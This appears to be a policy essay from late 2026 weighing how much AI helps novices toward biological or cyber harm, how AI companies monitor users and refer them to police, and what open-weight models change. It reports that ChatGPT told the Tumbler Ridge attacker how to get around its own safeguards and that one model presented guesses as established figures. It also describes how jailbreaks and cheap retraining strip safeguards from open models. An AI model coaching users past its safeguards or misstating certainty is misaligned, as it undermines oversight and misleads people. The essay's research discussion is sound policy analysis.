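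Participants worked for eight weeks, four hours a day, in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. They had to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

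| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What experts and experienced forecasters had predicted for all three | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. They also overestimated how well novices would do without AI. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

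But comparing four people with five gives only weak evidence. The trial's confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and almost certainly did not transform their abilities.

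Hong and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to a real attack. In some ways their trial was easier than a real attack, because they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and tested the tasks separately rather than as one project. In other ways it was harder, because participants could not study at home, had only eight weeks, and in many cases hardly learned to use the models (40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to look at). METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

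The Type-1 definition also concerns how many people can do something, regardless of where their ability comes from. Five of 76 people completed the core tasks with the internet alone. If one novice in fifteen can do that when given a laboratory, then part of what has protected the world so far is that the steps the trial left out are difficult and few people want to try.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

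One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits this explanation, because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in writing. If tacit knowledge is the barrier, better chatbots may not lower it much.

A reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND points the other way. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original coding implied that 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials had ordered the right ones, which made their later failures look like failures of technique. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had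 used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice, especially when participants asked vague questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. So the trial's result may already be out of date, which is probably the most important thing to know about it. The 41 per cent figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, though, since the people who picked a workable approach may also have been the more careful ones.

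In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that the barrier was never as high as people suppose. They separate manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They think the simplest route to biological harm needs only manual techniques. To show how common basic skills are, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Their case rests mainly on their own laboratory experience, and the low completion rates in the trial are a reason to doubt that weeks are enough for the harder tasks.

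At that rate, the United States alone would produce about 1.3 million graduates in ten years. If one in a million people were willing to attempt mass murder, one or two of those graduates would be.

### What the companies find

AI companies' own pre-release tests cover newer models than the trial did. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

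Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, so as a precaution it treats the model as though it does. It rates the catastrophic risk that remains in this category with its misuse safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible".

Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22 per cent. Biology specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it zero.

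Anthropic's testers also noticed that the model made optimistic plans, presented guesses as if they were established figures, and corrected itself when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the errors, while others kept them. This would explain why AI helped novices so little in the laboratory, and it suggests that people with some training will gain the ability to do harm before beginners do. In Anthropic's trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

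Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold, mainly because it has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The company reached the same conclusion about the model's successor in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans on harmless stand-ins for dangerous problems. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

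Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new model's safety documents, agrees with the verdict but is uneasy about how Anthropic reached it. The company does not specify what score would have crossed the line, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch the decisive step before it happened. The evidence comes from small groups of experts whom the company selects. It is the best public evidence on current models, but it is much weaker than a randomized trial.

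### How many people would want to?

Bostrom expects that some people would be willing to attack because human beings vary so much. The motives he lists are ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He thinks that after a first attack the idea would occur to people everywhere.

Few groups are known to have sought weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom's two examples are Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which he thinks would probably have used such weapons if they had obtained them. Aum is the more instructive example because it had money, science graduates and several years in which the police left it largely alone. It released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody. It then turned to sarin, and its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway, killed 14 people. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft on 11 September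 2001 and never used a biological or nuclear weapon.

If a hundred people in each of these groups knew of the plans and supported them (an invented number, to give a sense of scale), that would be 200 people out of some 6 billion, or one in 30 million. This is far below Bostrom's figure of one in a million, but it counts only people who tried when success was very unlikely. Anyone who wanted to kill millions but saw no way to do it is missing from the record, so the historical rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

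Airline pilots offer a different check, because each already has the means to kill hundreds of people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for a few other crashes since the early 1980s. Even if a million people worked as airline pilots over that time, several in a million would have deliberately crashed a plane, even though airlines screen their pilots.

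Most of these pilots were suicidal. They killed the people on board, and there is little reason to think they wanted to kill everybody else. So one in a million is a believable share for people who would kill hundreds if they easily could. The record neither supports nor rules out that figure for people who would start a pandemic, which might also kill their own family. The willing share probably falls as the harm grows, which matters because Bostrom's argument needs either very many attackers or extremely destructive ones.

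Companies that monitor how people use their models now have some evidence. Anthropic (2026) described misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including biology, cyber operations and conventional weapons, and warned that it had chosen the most notable cases, not typical ones. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) describes five of the biological cases, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons. Because the users were scientists, these cases do not support the fear of unskilled attackers. They also do not show that the scientists wanted to use weapons, since much ordinary research on dangerous diseases could support weapons too.

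### How much harm would one success do?

Covid-19 killed roughly 20 million people, about a sixtieth of the 1.2 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million, out of a world population of less than 2 billion.

A person who used AI to recreate a known disease could therefore commit one of the worst crimes in history and still fall far short of devastating civilization in Bostrom's sense. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns this kind of attack, which uses known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model can cross that threshold without creating a Type-1 vulnerability, unless so many people use it that attacks on this scale come one after another.

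Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people killing billions with a single release of a new pathogen, one much worse than anything in nature. Testing chatbots cannot show whether such a pathogen is biologically possible. If it is, the ability to design it falls under Anthropic's higher threshold, which the company's models have not crossed. On current evidence, AI has plausibly made the less destructive attack easier for people with some training, but has not put the more destructive one within reach of small groups.

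Bostrom's threshold is arbitrary, and a government that expected a man-made pandemic to kill 20 million people would not wait for one that killed a billion. This is a reason to act on biological risk. But mass surveillance has the same drawbacks whichever danger justifies it, so the smaller danger makes a weaker case for it.

### Computer attacks

Computer attacks are the clearest case of AI helping large numbers of malicious people. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with access to other companies' models bought from illicit resellers. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days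 of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of them to AI. Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not a new kind of attack. It said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

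The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, a surge that VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited has doubled, from 700 or fewer to about 1,400. The constant share suggests that attackers have not become better at turning a given flaw into an attack, but both they and the people who repair software have more flaws to choose from.

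None of this comes near Bostrom's threshold. Very few computer attacks have killed anyone, and victims usually recover within weeks. Most attackers want money or secrets, which gives them a reason to keep their victims in business. Cyber crime is therefore an example of moderate harm becoming easier, but each attack does too little harm for the total to be devastating.

An attack that shut down a continent's electricity for months would be different, because people would die for lack of water, food and medicine. The FBI's warning about infrastructure is the reason to consider this possibility. But neither the British nor the American warning described anything on that scale, and the groups best able to carry out such an attack are states, which domestic police would not stop.

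### Near enough to prepare for?

Some people read this evidence as a warning that the threshold is close. The laboratory trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and newer models no longer make some of their worst mistakes. Models score far above human experts on tests of knowledge, and companies can no longer rule out that their products help people with a science degree to make known weapons. If protection takes years to build, as Bostrom believes, work on it should start before a trial shows a large effect.

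METR uses similar reasoning to reach a milder conclusion. It argues that because safeguards take months to develop, AI companies should have them tested and ready before trials find an urgent need for them. This supports preparing filters and access controls at a few companies much more than it supports preparing a system that watches everyone. The danger might be near enough to justify those controls but still too uncertain to justify mass surveillance.

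The other reading is that AI has raised the risk without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. The forecasters who expected a large effect in the laboratory were wrong, nobody has used AI to cause mass deaths, and the best models still fail at the original design work an extreme weapon would require. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition about the prospect of AI-made biological weapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient. On this view AI is a grey ball, and societies should respond to it as they do to other dangerous technologies.

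The second reading fits the evidence better as of December 2026. But a few new results could overturn it, because it depends on weaknesses in the models, and those weaknesses have been shrinking.

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to settle the question. METR proposes running such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, a small sum compared with what AI companies spend. METR gives a difference of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment. If about 7 per cent of the internet group succeeded, a trial of the same size would probably detect a difference that large. If 2026 models again made little difference, the claim that skill is the barrier would be much stronger.

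Trials with trained biologists matter at least as much, since biologists seem likely to benefit from AI first. These trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to define, and researchers must ensure that the study itself does not produce anything dangerous. A sign that a model had reached the higher threshold would be independent experts rating its original plans as feasible, instead of 3 out of 10.

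Motive is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because nobody can run a trial to find out how many people would kill millions if they could. The most direct evidence would be a count of the serious attempts that police and AI companies stop, with an honest account of how many turned out to be harmless. Ten well-documented plots a year by unconnected people would make Bostrom's figure look plausible, and a decade of widespread access to capable models with no such plots would make it look far too high.

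## How do AI companies watch their users now?

AI companies are in the best position to count such plots, because they already monitor everyone who uses their hosted models. OpenAI has published the most detail about its monitoring, much of it after a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Months before the shooting, OpenAI staff had reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, banned the account and decided not to tell the police.

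### From a flagged message to a ban

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post published on 28 April 2026. Software checks what users write and how they behave. The simpler tools include blocklists of forbidden items and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before they answer) handle cases that depend on meaning. OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may look different beside the others.

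When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss it, find that it broke the rules, or pass it on for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. It can also close the user's other accounts. Users can appeal. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the danger against set criteria. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

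Some investigations cover many accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a network promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia.

On 30 October OpenAI announced measures that need no human reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information a user could misuse if that user's recent chats contain warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define these warning signs. A user might therefore get a worse answer to an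 innocent question without knowing why.

Reviewers can read only a small fraction of what the software scans. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. People also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

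OpenAI did not state in its April post how long it keeps flagged conversations. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests a minimum of eight months, because that long after banning the account, OpenAI still had enough on file to reassess it and conclude that the company should have gone to the police.

A ban also applies at only one company. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, JP de Mello Barreto noted that a banned user can move to another model or use several at once to avoid detection. The commentary therefore calls for a central reporting system that would alert other developers. American companies already report child abuse images to a central body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

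### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who killed eight people in February 2026. Some employees considered alerting the Canadian police when the account was banned, according to Osman (2026) of the Canadian news site The Logic. OpenAI's rule required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the user's messages did not point to an imminent risk.

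Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later the company wrote to him that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. It said it would have referred the banned account to the police under the new rules. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police forces and better detection of people who return after a ban. The attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only later, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

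Solomon later announced that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked. The company also did not answer repeated questions from Global News about when it had changed its criteria.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). An American journalist obtained some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. In them, ChatGPT told the attacker how to get around its own safeguards, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

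Detection worked in this case, but OpenAI set the threshold for a referral too high, and its ban removed the account it was watching without removing the user. Better classifiers would not have fixed either problem. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred this attacker to the police, but it loosened the criteria with this attacker in mind. Looser criteria will also lead it to report more harmless people, and how many depends on how often threatening talk comes from people who mean it.

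### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It disclosed the figure in a post on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not give the number of users or conversations. If ChatGPT has roughly a billion users, OpenAI made one referral for every five million, but that ratio does not measure how many dangerous people it missed or how many harmless people it reported.

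OpenAI supported its claim with links to news reports of two cases, which Rijo describes. One concerned a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began about 20 June, so OpenAI probably made this referral before the quarter that the figure covers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The other case involved cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida.

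Anthropic also reports users to the police. In the autumn of 2026, its software flagged the chats of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). According to the sheriff, she admitted to using Claude like a diary. The case could be a prevented shooting or the prosecution of someone who wrote down a violent fantasy. The charge does not settle which, because it concerns the threat itself.

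Referrals over violence are a small part of what passes between OpenAI and the authorities, as its *Trust & transparency* page makes clear.

| Contact with the authorities | Who starts it | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports to NCMEC | OpenAI, under a legal duty | 126,597 | January–June 2026 |
| Requests for account data without conversations | Governments | 620 | January–June 2026 |
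| Requests for the content of conversations | Governments | 146 | January–June 2026 |
| Emergency requests | Governments | 28 | January–June 2026 |
| Referrals to law enforcement | OpenAI, by choice | over 200 | July–September 2026 |

OpenAI sent about 700 child-safety reports a day, roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals, although several reports can concern the same user. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 lists 224 non-content requests, nearly triple the number six months earlier, and 75 content requests, nearly double. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests.

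OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first will cover the second half of 2026, with anonymized examples and what the company calls relevant data, but OpenAI has not committed to particular statistics. A useful report would state how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read, how many users OpenAI banned or referred to the police, and what the police found. It would also count the attacks by ChatGPT users whom OpenAI had missed or chosen not to report.

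### What about mass-casualty weapons?

These cases involve guns, threats and harassment, and OpenAI has not said whether any of its referrals concerned a biological or chemical weapon. Its rules forbid using its services to develop weapons, but neither the April post nor the October figure includes a count of such cases. The main public evidence is still the five biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report, and the scientists' intentions in those cases are unclear.

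A process that OpenAI built for shootings may not suit a biological plot. Someone planning a shooting may write about whom they hate and can act within days, while someone trying to make a pathogen would probably need months and might never mention violence. OpenAI refers a user when it sees an imminent risk, and a plot with months of laboratory work ahead would meet that test late or never. If a company dropped the imminence requirement, it would be reporting people for the subject of their questions, and most of them would be researchers.

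This makes the 200 referrals weaker evidence that provider monitoring can prevent catastrophic misuse. They do show that a company can scan conversations on a huge scale, pick out a few and send them to police in another country. A system for preventing biological attacks would need those abilities, along with reviewers who know enough biology to tell a strange experiment from a dangerous one.

### What American law allows

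The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but it has broad exceptions. According to de Mello Barreto, a company may monitor with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of its business, or to protect its own rights and property. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether that is enough. A company may also disclose information to the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. American law would therefore probably have allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account if it had judged the danger immediate, but de Mello Barreto found no clear federal duty to report such threats as of March 2025.

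The law on child sexual abuse material is stricter. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report such material to NCMEC if they find it, but does not require them to look for it. This gap has a constitutional purpose, because the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government but not by a private company searching its own service. If the state ordered the search, the company might count as its agent, and a search without a warrant could be unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit appeals court relied on this distinction in *United States v. Rosenow*, noting that companies are free not to search their users' data.

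Legislators could copy this arrangement for AI misuse. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and signed a narrower law in 2025.

### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

A company that must report whatever it finds can avoid the duty by looking less closely. It has reason to do so, because each report takes staff time and may anger customers, and a company that sees a threat and doesn't report it can be sued. British Columbia's case against OpenAI rests on the fact that OpenAI had flagged the conversations. The province would have had a harder case against a company that never scanned them.

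Companies can lawfully avoid monitoring user content by encrypting it so that they cannot read it. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but cannot detect them in WhatsApp messages, which are end-to-end encrypted by default. AI companies could similarly limit what they see by running models on users' own devices or by developing homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted. Both would also protect ordinary users' privacy, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a company cared about privacy or wanted to avoid reporting misuse.

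So far, OpenAI has searched for child abuse material despite the weak duty. In November 2026 it released a new detection tool, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. But this material is illegal in itself, hash-matching finds known images with little effort, and hardly any customers object. Conversations about violence or biology are mostly lawful and take much more judgement to assess, so companies would be more tempted not to look.

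### Could the state require records instead?

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 comes closer to compulsory monitoring. It requires banks to keep records of their customers and transactions, and to report transactions above certain thresholds whether or not anyone is in danger. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, it mattered to the court that the government needed legal process to see the records, that the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records clearly served law enforcement. A law for AI could similarly require providers to keep records of a few high-risk patterns, such as attempts to get help with biological weapons. This would avoid the problem of imminence, and companies could not escape the duty by not monitoring their users.

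Courts may reject the comparison with banks, however. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. That would leave AI chats with little protection. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court protected location records held by phone companies. Courts have since considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid handing them over.

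De Mello Barreto applies these three factors to AI. Chats can expose intimate thoughts more directly than location data can, and AI services reach huge numbers of people. The third factor is weaker because users choose what to type, but it will grow stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software and hard to avoid at work. By this reasoning, a law requiring companies to record every conversation would be constitutionally suspect, but one limited to narrow categories might be upheld.

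*Carpenter* limits the government but does not stop a company from reading chats on its own initiative. American law could therefore protect users better against monitoring that Congress has debated and limited than against monitoring that a company designs itself. De Mello Barreto thinks clear rules could improve privacy, since a company unsure of its obligations may hand over more than it has to.

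### Canada and Europe

The Logic reported that after Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its practices quickly or face legislation through planned bills on privacy and online harms. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, objected that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its software detects alarming behaviour. The clinic also described talks about a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. The company would still choose what to flag.

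Michael Geist, a law professor at the same university, opposed a reporting duty in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) and called for companies to be more open instead. A duty with penalties would give companies a reason to report anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort through the reports. Openness alone would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it might have exposed OpenAI's high reporting threshold before the attack.

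The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It also bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor, so, like the American statute on abuse images, it requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but it is unsettled how far the rules for hosting services apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

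## What changes when anyone can download the model?

OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker only because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see their prompts or cut off their access.

### What a developer gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the use of monitoring, classifiers and bans, because all three depend on controlling access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute. The developer can't withdraw the model either, because people will have copied it. A company can fix a dangerous flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

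Refusals can also be removed, because developers train a model to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. A report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

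Many users would not need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu. But AISI, which sells no models, also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other Chinese models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that one of these, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

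A government can still influence what developers publish. After publication, it can watch the physical materials an attacker needs, or it can watch people.

### How far behind are open models?

One way to measure how far open models lag behind hosted ones is to find how long ago a hosted model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests of general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI has its own general index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports on a version that covers only cybersecurity.

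| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 3 | December 2026 |
| General ability (Raschka) | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 6 | December 2026 |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average of the best open models | 4 | January–May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, China) | 6–7 | October 2026 |
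| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, China) | 4–7 | July 2026 |

AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. None of these figures measures how well a model could help with a biological weapon, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

Even so, people can now download models that score higher on general capability than one its own developer thought too risky to release without extra protection. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 152. Anthropic was being cautious, though, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that they gave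 novices little practical help.

### Who makes them, and who uses them?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) ranks models by how much text they handled in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight of the top ten were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also reports that 79 per cent of developers in a 2026 survey used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones.

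The best open models are too big for a home computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 550 gigabytes even when compressed, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. But models that can run on consumer graphics cards are a year or less behind the best models, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Anyone who doesn't want to wait can rent a server to run a larger model.

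John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the committees on China and on homeland security, concluded in the House report that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers or has a contract with them, so sales figures are a poor guide to how many people use the models.

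A company can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), developers have made more than 170,000 models from Qwen alone.

The chairs are worried about dependence on China rather than mass murder, and they want American companies to offer their own open-weight models. That might reduce dependence, but it wouldn't restore monitoring, because an American developer can't see what happens on a user's machine either.

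### Does open release lead to watching people?

The argument that downloadable models strengthen the case for mass surveillance builds on Bostrom's. Suppose a hosted model could teach novices to make a pandemic pathogen, but its provider blocked such requests. A few months later, someone would publish a comparable model without the block. Nobody could recall it, so the knowledge would be as hard to control as the glass and metal in Bostrom's thought experiment. If the physical materials were also easy to get, his case for watching everyone would apply.

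On this view, provider monitoring only delays misuse. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. If open models also trailed it by three to seven months, an equally capable one would appear between December 2026 and April 2027.

Provider monitoring would still catch people who don't bother to switch to a downloaded model. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, although open-weight models were freely available. Even the scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases used Claude. But someone who spends months preparing a mass killing has more time and more reason to be careful.

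The argument also assumes that open models will contain the dangerous knowledge, that defences won't be ready in time, and that the models will add much to what an attacker could already do.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Refusal training teaches a model not to output dangerous information it has learned. A developer could instead remove that information from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

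In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of several models' training data, then tried to teach the models that knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly 2,000 books' worth. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

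This is the best technical reason to doubt that open release must end in surveillance, but it has limits. The filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters. Ergo is about 160 times larger, and a larger model may infer more of the missing information from the data that remains. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would protect least against people who already had good sources. Filtering is probably also less useful for cybersecurity, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing it.

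Other researchers have tried to make weights resist retraining without filtering the data. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined some of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat protections that had looked durable.

An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest protection, so filtering would work only if every leading developer did it. At present that depends mainly on a few Chinese companies, some of which publish models with weak safeguards.

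### Can staged release buy enough time?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, only to selected organisations that defend software. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs before GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with similar skill at building attacks, came out about five months later.

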